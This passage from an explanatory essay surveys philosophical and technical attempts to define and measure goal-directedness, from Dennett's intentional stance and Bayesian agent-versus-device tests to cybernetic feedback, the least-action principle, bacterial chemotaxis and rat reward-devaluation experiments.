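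Another example in the thread was a class of teenagers who trade shares with pretend money. They don't care who ends up rich, and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers, such as 666, for a moment. The market will then be full of easy profits that no one bothers to take. Someone else replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving more sensible traders to set the prices. That is probably true if there are any such traders. But this would only change who trades, and the bankrupt teenagers would still want the prices to show their favourite numbers.

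A program can also be useful without choosing its actions only by their outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* describes a trading program that makes the trade a profit maximiser would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. It maximises a utility function over actions, and it gives up profits only where the law forbids them. The essay accepts that such a program may be harder to train, because profits and losses arrive every day while courts take far longer to decide what was illegal. Theorems about preferences can't be used to predict how common such programs will become, because that depends on the cost of training them, what customers want and how well they compete.

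Yudkowsky's point still holds as a claim about what training and evolution tend to produce. When they reward results, we can expect the survivors to act as if they ranked those results, at least in circumstances like the ones that shaped them. But rewarding results needn't produce a creature that considers them, as the example of the bird with the switch shows.

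## How can one measure whether a system pursues a goal?

A bird controlled by a simple switch and a bird that dreads starving could visit the same feeding places every afternoon, and an observer who saw only the visits couldn't tell them apart. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the observer could still usefully ask whether assuming that the bird wants to survive predicts its visits better than the other available methods. Researchers have since turned this question into formulas that score systems. Critics doubt that the scores describe the system itself rather than the observer's way of modelling it.

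### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how a chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move. She could trace the electric currents through its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. She could also read its program and assume that every part works as designed, which he called the design stance. But the best chess computers of 1971 were too complicated for either method. Her best hope was to work out the most rational move for a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and to expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

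The intentional stance doesn't predict what a computer will do when its circuits are flooded, or when a flaw in its program makes it overlook a good move. It also rarely narrows the prediction to a single action. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Still, narrowing the prediction to half a dozen moves is a considerable success for someone who knows nothing about the program.

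Anyone can apply the intentional stance to anything. Dennett imagined that the lectern in his lecture room believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. These attitudes correctly predict that the lectern will stay put. He still ruled it out as an intentional system, because everyone already knew what it would do and he had made up the belief and desire to fit. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot has the same defect.

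Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples from Dennett's later work. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws predict its path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. The third is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo, a Go program made by the AI company DeepMind. One of AlphaGo's neural networks plays well even without searching ahead. To describe that network's mechanism, we would mostly have to list a great many apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts good moves. So the intentional stance can work very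 well on a system that reacts to each position without considering any future ones.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that attributing a goal to a system adds something when no single mechanism accounts for the same behaviour. An animal may look for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and probably no single mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal seeks food then brings together facts that physiology treats separately. A thermostat does everything by one mechanism, so by this standard attributing a goal to it adds nothing.

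If the test is whether ascribing goals to a system helps an observer predict it, a system might count as having goals for a dull observer and not for a clever one. In 1971 Dennett seemed to accept this, since he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. Ten years later he discouraged that reading by imagining Martians who could predict from physics alone exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argued that the Martians would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. He concluded that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

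### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a rule that gives a probability for each action on the basis of what the system has observed and done. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that usually picks the best action for it. The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, and then applies Bayes' rule:

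P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over all the agents, or all the devices, under consideration.

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has one of the balloons as its goal and knows the map. It takes a best step with probability 1 − ε, and all values of ε between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. Each possible device reacts only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, each with its own unknown probabilities for the next move.

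Suppose that the triangle takes ten steps to the right, straight towards the red balloon but not yet reaching it, and that each step is the only best one. If it wants the red balloon, the probability of this behaviour is the average of (1 − ε)^10 over all values of ε, which is 1/11. But the observer didn't know beforehand which of the four balloons it wanted, so the agent hypothesis gives a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. (The true figure is very slightly higher, because an agent that wanted another balloon might have gone this way by mistake.)

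Now suppose that the triangle is a device. Its situation never changes, because it always has an empty cell in front of it and has just moved right. Only one set of four probabilities matters, and if all such sets are equally likely, the chance of ten moves to the right is

3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 286/330, or about 0.87.

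The agent hypothesis does better because it predicts the triangle's direction in advance. An observer who knows that the triangle wants the red balloon gives the first step a probability of 1/2 and only has to learn how reliably the triangle takes the best step. If the observer instead thinks the triangle is a device, each of the four moves starts with a probability of 1/4, and the observer also has to learn which one the triangle favours.

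A bend in the path makes the case for an agent much stronger. Suppose the triangle moves right five times, meets a wall, and then moves up five times, with the balloon still further up. If each step is still the single best move, the agent hypothesis gives this path the same probability as before, 1/44. But a device would have passed through three situations and would need a separate habit for each, so the device hypothesis gives the path a probability of only 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35 = 1/7,840. The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore rises above 0.99.

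In the experiments, Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along various paths and calculated the probability for each:

| What the triangle did | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Under 0.001 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Over 0.999 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Under 0.001 |
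| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Over 0.999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The slow route to the balloon still looks purposeful because a simple device would probably not have reached the balloon at all. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed agents to do so occasionally. If the calculation had assumed that agents never switch goals, the result would have strongly favoured the device hypothesis.

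For random movement, the device hypothesis beats the agent hypothesis by about 12 to 1, but neither fits well. The random path is about 20 times more probable if we assume that all four moves are equally likely at every step than it is under the device hypothesis. The formula only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the favoured one describes the system well.

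The triangle that turned at walls could be described as having the goal of avoiding them. The experiment considered only the four balloons as possible goals, so it didn't measure how well avoiding walls would explain the triangle's behaviour.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with chance, rather than with predictions based on a mechanism. It defines a system's decisions as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict them by supposing that the system is trying to maximise that function. The paper calls this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

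To calculate it, we first need to know what a system with a given goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would always succeed. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its degree of success. (Entropy is the measure of randomness here, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely.) For a single decision, these policies follow the formula that Choi and colleagues used for shoppers who make errors, with the probability of each option proportional to e^(γu). The score of a decision is then

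score = highest average of [ln(probability the policy gives to the actual action) − ln(1/number of possible actions)]

where "highest" means that we use whichever of these policies predicts the system best. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese, which is equally often on its left and on its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The policy that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it predicts is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

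We can read the score as the average evidence each choice provides against pure chance. Twenty choices would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about 47 to 1 for the 80% mouse, and would favour it by about a million to one for the perfect mouse.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the policy with the lowest possible expected utility predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, and twenty misses in a row are no more likely by accident than twenty hits. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

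This test is more lenient than Dennett's. A mouse that turns towards any smell of cheese by simple reflex still gets the full 0.69, even though the reflex predicts its movements just as well as the goal does. We can conclude from the score that the mouse's movements are related to the cheese, but not that a goal best describes that relation.

Doing well at an easy task is also weak evidence of a goal, for much the same reason that passing GARP on two budgets is weak evidence of maximising. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid called CliffWorld, where a traveller has to reach a corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The best policy scored lower for pursuing the target as the target grew, because more policies would have done well.

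### Which goals to consider

When a system's goal is unknown, as it often is, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of candidate utility functions and report the highest score that any of them gives. This score stayed high with a larger target in CliffWorld. The best policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one the researchers had designed it for.

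The score depends heavily on which utility functions we consider. Suppose a mouse runs left every time, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 if we consider only utility functions that depend on getting the cheese, but 0.69 if we consider functions that depend on where the mouse ends up, since "wants to be on the left" predicts its behaviour perfectly. A mouse that can't turn right because of a bad leg would get the same scores if we wrongly counted "right" among its options.

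If the candidate functions can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one candidate rewards whatever the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model for being directed towards the text it writes. But if the candidates leave out what the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

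The measure also can't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the more distant one. If the mouse can be fed only by reaching the cheese, its score for reaching the cheese will be at least as high as its score for being fed. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant result, but a high score for reaching the cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

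### Goals that are shorter than rules

We could allow every utility function and penalise the complicated ones, instead of choosing the candidates by hand. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, describing a device that always makes the same move in the same situation takes 48 bits, two for each of its 24 situations, while naming one of four balloons as the goal takes only two. When the triangle heads for a balloon, the goal therefore seems to be a much shorter description of its behaviour.

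The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns this difference into a general measure. It defines a system's "telos" as the length of the shortest program that produces its behaviour, minus the length of the shortest utility function that the behaviour maximises, plus a constant. The more the program's length exceeds the utility function's, the more purposive the behaviour. The constant covers the extra length needed to turn any program into the trivial utility function that rewards following it.

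A utility function that gives everything a value of 0 is extremely short, and every behaviour maximises it. The measure therefore adds the number of binary digits needed to pick out the system's behaviour from all those that maximise the function. If four equally simple behaviours maximise it, this adds two digits. The all-zero function excludes no behaviour, so the measure adds nearly the full length of the behaviour's description, which cancels the saving from using such a short function.

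According to the essay, an imaginary machine that makes as many paperclips as it can would have a very high telos. It responds appropriately to every obstacle, which takes very many rules, but its goal fits into a short program that recognises paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal of giving the right answers takes as long to state as the rules for producing them. The essay places people between the two, arguing that no utility function would describe a person much more briefly than a list of evolved habits does.

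But a goal produces behaviour only together with a model of the world and a planner, and the measured telos depends on whether we count their length. The shortest program for the paperclip machine's behaviour might consist of its goal and a general planning procedure. The rules would then be longer than the goal only by the length of that procedure, which is the same for all goals, and the machine's telos would be much lower than the essay suggests.

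Orseau and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they considered extending their method to all possible programs. If only program length counts, a device can include a planner by adding a fixed amount of length, so the advantage of calling something an agent is limited. If running time counts too, slow calculations count against devices but not against agents, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating for this by counting the length of the agent's goal twice. That choice may be sensible, but a different correction could give a different answer. No program can calculate the shortest description in every case, so in practice any such measure has to rely on approximations.

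### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, there is no cheese, so all policies are equally good at getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

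The score is 0 in all three cases. Without cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is a coin toss, which predicts no better than chance. The same applies to the black hole. The stone has only one option, so guessing already predicts its behaviour perfectly and no goal can improve on that. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the mouse without cheese scores 0, but object that 0 is also the highest score possible there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of a goal.

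Part of the objection still holds, because a hungry mouse in an empty cage may want cheese very much and still score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is no goal. A low score can therefore mean that the system doesn't have the goal, that it can't reach it, or that nothing it could do would make a difference.

The measure doesn't solve the problem of granularity, which is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. If all the cheese in the experiment is cheddar, the mouse gets the same score for pursuing cheddar as for pursuing cheese. We could test that distinction by adding some brie, but someone can always propose a finer one that we haven't tested.

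I expect this wouldn't have troubled Dennett, because he didn't think desires were always so precise. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

People who want beans rarely want a definite number of them, so there is usually no fact about how many they want until someone makes them choose. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheddar in particular. But it can still be an objective fact that "it wants cheese" predicts where the mouse will go and "it wants to be on the left" doesn't.

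Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. Existing methods can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure may require too much computation for large problems even with a single system. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that competing mice have no goals to measure.

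### Looking inside

An observer who can look inside a system can use more evidence than its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which one has to act without seeing the whole situation. Given such a problem and a model of the system, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about what it can't see, and whether it acts optimally given those beliefs. The mouse that goes to visible cheese 80% of the time would fail this strict test if the goal in question is getting the cheese.

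In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera try to measure goal-directedness from the internals of a language model. They start from a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting a given policy by picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by picking policies at random. In small artificial worlds with ten states, a simple program could estimate from a policy's features which method had produced it. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often.

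Xu and Rivera then trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model made by Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token of a text, and others on only one token picked at random. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. It still worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that received feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds. So the activations reflect how the models were trained. But Xu and Rivera only assume, by analogy with rewards that come rarely, that feedback on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed.

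Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work in general, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given a network's raw weights identified its task no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect a goal to be represented the same way in every network, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who looked at activations and compared copies of a single model.

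Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model navigate mazes drawn in text, and trained classifiers to decode from its activations where it represented itself and the target as being. The classifiers recovered only a rough map, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This kind of evidence can help distinguish a system that isn't pursuing the target from one that is pursuing it but represents its location wrongly, which is very hard to do from moves alone.

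Their behavioural tests also show that a system's apparent errors can come from an attraction to something other than its target. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wasteful moves took it closer to the key. An observer who considered only the target would have attributed these moves to incompetence.

### Frames of reference

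Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer must make first. They call these choices a reference frame. On the account of agency they adopt, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on the frame.

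We can count a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of reaching that temperature. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we count any change of output, but not if we require the rule itself to change. Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that these judgements depend on how we choose to describe the system, and leave a formal proof to later work.

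The measures above largely support Abel and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues had to choose which goals and devices to consider, and MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on the candidate utility functions. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They themselves mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees predicts nothing that "it is stuck at 20 degrees" doesn't, so attributing the goal to it fails Dennett's test.

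Once the observer has chosen a frame, anyone who does the calculation will get the same scores. The mouse that always runs left scores 0 for pursuing cheese and 0.69 for pursuing a place on the left. We can't tell just from watching it run whether it is drawn to something on the left or simply can't turn right. To find out, we could, for example, block the way left and see whether it finds another route.

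## What separates acting for an outcome from merely tending towards it?

Suppose we block the mouse's way left and it finds another route. We can then rule out a bad leg, and it seems reasonable to say the mouse is after something on the left. But a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl from whichever side we push it, and nobody thinks the marble is after anything. If behaviour is purposeful when it happens because of the outcome it tends to bring about, we have to define "because" so that it covers the mouse but not the marble.

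### Steering by error

Engineers in the Second World War built torpedoes that steered themselves towards a target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) treated such machines as a model of purpose in general. It became the founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation", in space or time, with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into the way it works.

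The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. Suppose it points 8 degrees to the right of a ship, and each correction turns it by k times the remaining error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. With k = 2.5, the torpedo overshoots every time, and the error goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, fail in much the same way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

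Some purposeful movements are too fast for feedback to correct them midway. A snake's strike at a frog is over before new visual information could reach its muscles. Other purposeful movements involve prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows whatever attracts it.

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that these definitions were far too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever things moved around it. He also objected that they never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. In that sense, a clock that runs down at midnight has reached a correlation with an event, so the definition no longer excludes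 clocks.

*The Things We Do* quotes an example from *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor's objections, in which a car steered by either a person or a machine chases a man. Which one is steering may make no difference to someone predicting the car's path. Taylor answered that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. An observer could also change the situation to look for a difference. If the man turns out to be a stranger who looks like the driver's enemy, the driver may brake, but the machine will carry on unless somebody has built it to respond to who the man is.

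### The marble in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed systems more exactly, without mentioning minds. Their approach relies on two properties, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. For example, a falcon flies to its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves.

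Nagel's standard example was the water content of blood, which is about 90%. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood. This description doesn't refer to the future or to anybody's wishes.

But the marble meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and returns if we push it away. We can even describe it as a maximiser if its utility is minus its height above the table, since the bottom of the bowl then has the highest utility it can reach. This utility function is short, and it predicts where the marble will come to rest after pushes we haven't tried yet. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the difficulty of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, because any system that returns to a state of balance raises it.

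Physics offers a grander example. The action of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole journey. The principle of least action holds that an object travelling between two given places in a given time takes the path with the least action. Suppose we throw a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catch it 2 seconds later, and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared. Among paths on which the height after t seconds is H × t(2 − t), so that the ball peaks at H metres, the action is

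action = (4/3) × (H² − 10H)

This comes to −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 and −32 for 6. The real ball rises 5 metres, as if it had compared the alternatives and picked the one with the lowest value. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who published an early version of the principle in the 1740s, took it as evidence of a wise creator.

Newton's laws give the same height of 5 metres from the ball's initial upward speed of 10 metres per second, without comparing any paths. The least-action calculation also required us to specify where the ball would be after 2 seconds. If somebody bats the ball away at the top, it follows a new path with the least action between different endpoints and doesn't return to our hand. So the ball minimises a quantity but lacks even the marble's persistence. The name "least action" is also slightly wrong, because when a pendulum is followed for more than half a full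 swing to and fro, its actual path has neither the least nor the greatest action, though tiny changes to the path still leave the action almost the same.

According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that the language of purpose isn't unique to biology, because principles such as least action let us describe classical mechanics in the same language. Using this language therefore commits us to very little, since a physicist can say that a ball "seeks" the path of least action and mean only that it follows Newton's laws.

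### Trying to exclude the marble

Nagel rejected the idea that marbles have goals, because nearly every process would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau rejects the proposal that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. He argues that there are surely undiscovered creatures whose goals interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give it a purpose.

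Nagel thought that marbles and pendulums were too simple to be goal-directed. He therefore required that several independent variables govern a goal-directed system, but did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau works through the possible interpretations. A deflecting force pushes the system away from the supposed goal, and a restoring force brings it back. The table applies these interpretations, and the older requirement that the system supply its own energy, to the marble and to a thermostat with a heater.

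| Proposed condition | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with heater | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system supplies its own energy | Excluded | Included | Excludes a bird soaring on the wind |
| At least two independent variables affect it | Included if the bowl floats on a choppy pond | Included | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature |
| It has at least two independent restoring forces | Included if the marble is steel and a magnet lies beneath | Excluded if the heater is the only one | Adding a magnet doesn't create a purpose |
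| Its restoring forces are also coordinated | Excluded | Excluded if the heater is the only one | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
| Its deflecting and restoring forces are independent | Excluded | Excluded | Excludes any system that reliably corrects disturbances |
| The forces would be independent if not for the system's own structure | Included | Included | Breaking the bowl ends the balance, just as disconnecting the heater does |

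None of these conditions gives the right answer for every variation of the marble, the thermostat and the blood. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without mentioning value. The bottom of the bowl is no better for the marble than the rim, whereas a woodpecker needs the grub it is hunting for. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama make the related proposal that goals be grounded in what an organism does to keep itself going. This would exclude the marble, but also the thermostat, which does nothing to maintain itself.

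These conditions are also hard to apply when behaviour fails. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. Its behaviour doesn't reach any goal, so it can't show plasticity or persistence with respect to one. We might say that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby objects that its owner might have put down a plate of salmon at that moment, and the cat would have forgotten about the mouse, although it had been hunting mice until then. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, but that wasn't why it was crouching there. We could add "provided that nothing gets in the way", but if this covers anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes trivially true.

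For these reasons, Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, proposes that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. Nothing in the outside world can then serve as its goal, but a state inside the fish that represents the stream could still explain where it swims. The marble has no such state. The thermostat may have one, since it compares the temperature of the room with the position of its dial. People disagree about whether that position represents 20 degrees or merely causes the heater to switch off at 20 degrees, and Tugby doubts that simple systems literally represent anything.

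Okasha also considers the possibility that goal-directed systems have nothing in common except that they remind us of a person trying to do something. A tadpole growing into a frog, a firefly's display and a thermostat may all have this effect, and people see intentions everywhere from an early age. I think this could be true of the tadpole. It is less convincing for animals whose behaviour depends on what they have learned about an outcome, and experiments can identify some of these animals.

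### Random turns that lead somewhere

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can find its way towards sugar, although it is too small to detect much difference in concentration between its two ends. It swims roughly straight for about a second, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a new, nearly random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single bacteria under a microscope and found that runs towards higher concentrations of an attractant lasted longer than other runs. The bacterium can do this by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbling less often when the concentration has risen.

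We can calculate how far this gets it. Suppose that it can only move up or down the gradient, that it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and that each tumble is instantaneous and leaves it equally likely to go either way. If runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average and runs down last 1 second, then one of each takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down in 2.5 seconds. In general,

drift = speed × (up time − down time) / (up time + down time)

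which here is 20 × 0.5/2.5 = 4 micrometres per second. The bacterium covers a millimetre in a little over four minutes on average, though it could swim that far in 50 seconds if it knew the way.

After any one tumble, the bacterium is as likely to head down the gradient as up it. If the length of each run is also random, as it is in real bacteria, roughly two thirds of these imaginary bacteria will be further up the gradient after ten seconds than where they started. After 250 seconds, about 98% will be. An observer would see no sign of a goal in a single turn, but over four minutes would see the bacterium get further up the gradient from many starting points and recover from many wrong turns.

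The bacterium is plastic and persistent in following a signal that usually accompanies food, rather than in reaching food itself. Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and ignores some that it can. Okasha describes a similar case in plankton, which move up and down in the water each day in response to light. This probably helps them avoid predators, yet they would follow an artificial light that offered no such protection.

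According to Duke University's *Teleology*, the biologist Daniel McShea thinks that a larger field guides systems like bacteria and torpedoes from outside. For the bacterium, this field is the chemical gradient around it. This helps describe where the direction comes from, but gravity also guides the marble from outside. The bacterium, unlike the marble, has a mechanism that responds to the gradient in a way that natural selection has favoured.

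Goal-directed behaviour may not be enough to make an organism an agent. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* compares evolved goal-directed behaviour to a robot lawnmower's. If natural selection has already fixed the organism's response to every stimulus, the organism is carrying out a program rather than making decisions. The paper would reserve "agency" for cases where an organism has to weigh several goals and its evolved responses don't determine which course to take. This is much narrower than economists' use of the word, and it implies that a creature with one perfectly clear goal would never need to be an agent.

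### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is winding and hard to describe because the beach is full of ripples and pebbles. The ant may only be heading roughly for home and turning aside whenever something blocks its way. Simon thought that much of the complexity in human behaviour might also come from the environment.

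The same ant would walk nearly straight across a smooth floor. Inside a deep U-shaped wall with the closed end facing home, an ant following a simple enough rule would walk back and forth at the closed end, while a creature that could plan would turn round and walk out. The rule works on beaches only because they rarely contain such walls.

Explaining a Portia spider's route to its prey by a plan would be a mistake, even though the plan would predict the route quite well. Okasha reports that experiments have revealed a much simpler procedure. The spider chooses its direction at each moment according to whether it sees horizontal lines, and in its usual surroundings these lead it to the prey. It looks as if it plans because it takes long detours, even when they hide the prey from view, and seems to study the ground before setting off.

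People use such rules too. A fielder who catches a high ball behaves as if he had calculated where it would land, much as Friedman's billiards player behaves as if he knew the formulas. But he can get there by watching how the ball climbs in his view. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 10 metres per second horizontally and 15 upwards, and that there is no air resistance. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, it lands after 3 seconds, 30 metres away. Let A be the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball, and suppose for simplicity that his eyes are at ground level. The tangent of A is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him:

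| Where the fielder stands | tan A after 1 second | tan A after 2 seconds | What the ball seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres away | 0.67 | 2.00 | Climb faster and faster |
| 30 metres away | 0.50 | 1.00 | Climb steadily |
| 40 metres away | 0.33 | 0.50 | Climb more and more slowly |

If the climb speeds up, the ball will land behind him and he should run back. If it slows down, he should run forward. A fielder who keeps the climb steady will meet the ball without knowing where it will land. When the ball is already high, he can use a simpler version, which psychologists call the gaze heuristic, and run so that the angle itself stays constant. In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls and found that their running fitted the steady-climb rule. They typically reached the ball while still running, whereas someone who had worked out the landing place could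 have gone there and waited.

The rule explains how the fielder runs, but not why. If the umpire stops the game, the fielder will let the ball drop. A machine that applied the same rule to every flying object would chase the ball anyway. Someone can therefore follow a simple rule and still want to catch the ball, so we can't tell whether they act for an outcome just from how simple their method is. We have to see what they do when the outcome is no longer worth having.

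### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have run this test on rats for more than forty years. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. They then took the lever away and let some rats eat the pellets they had worked for, before injecting those rats with lithium chloride to make them ill. They did the same to other rats with the free pellets. After several such sessions, the rats refused the kind of pellet they had eaten before falling ill.

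Finally, the experimenters put the lever back, but this time it delivered nothing. The rats that now disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the rats that disliked the free ones. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also hadn't learned at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty, since it no longer led to anything. They seem to have learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad, and then combined the two.

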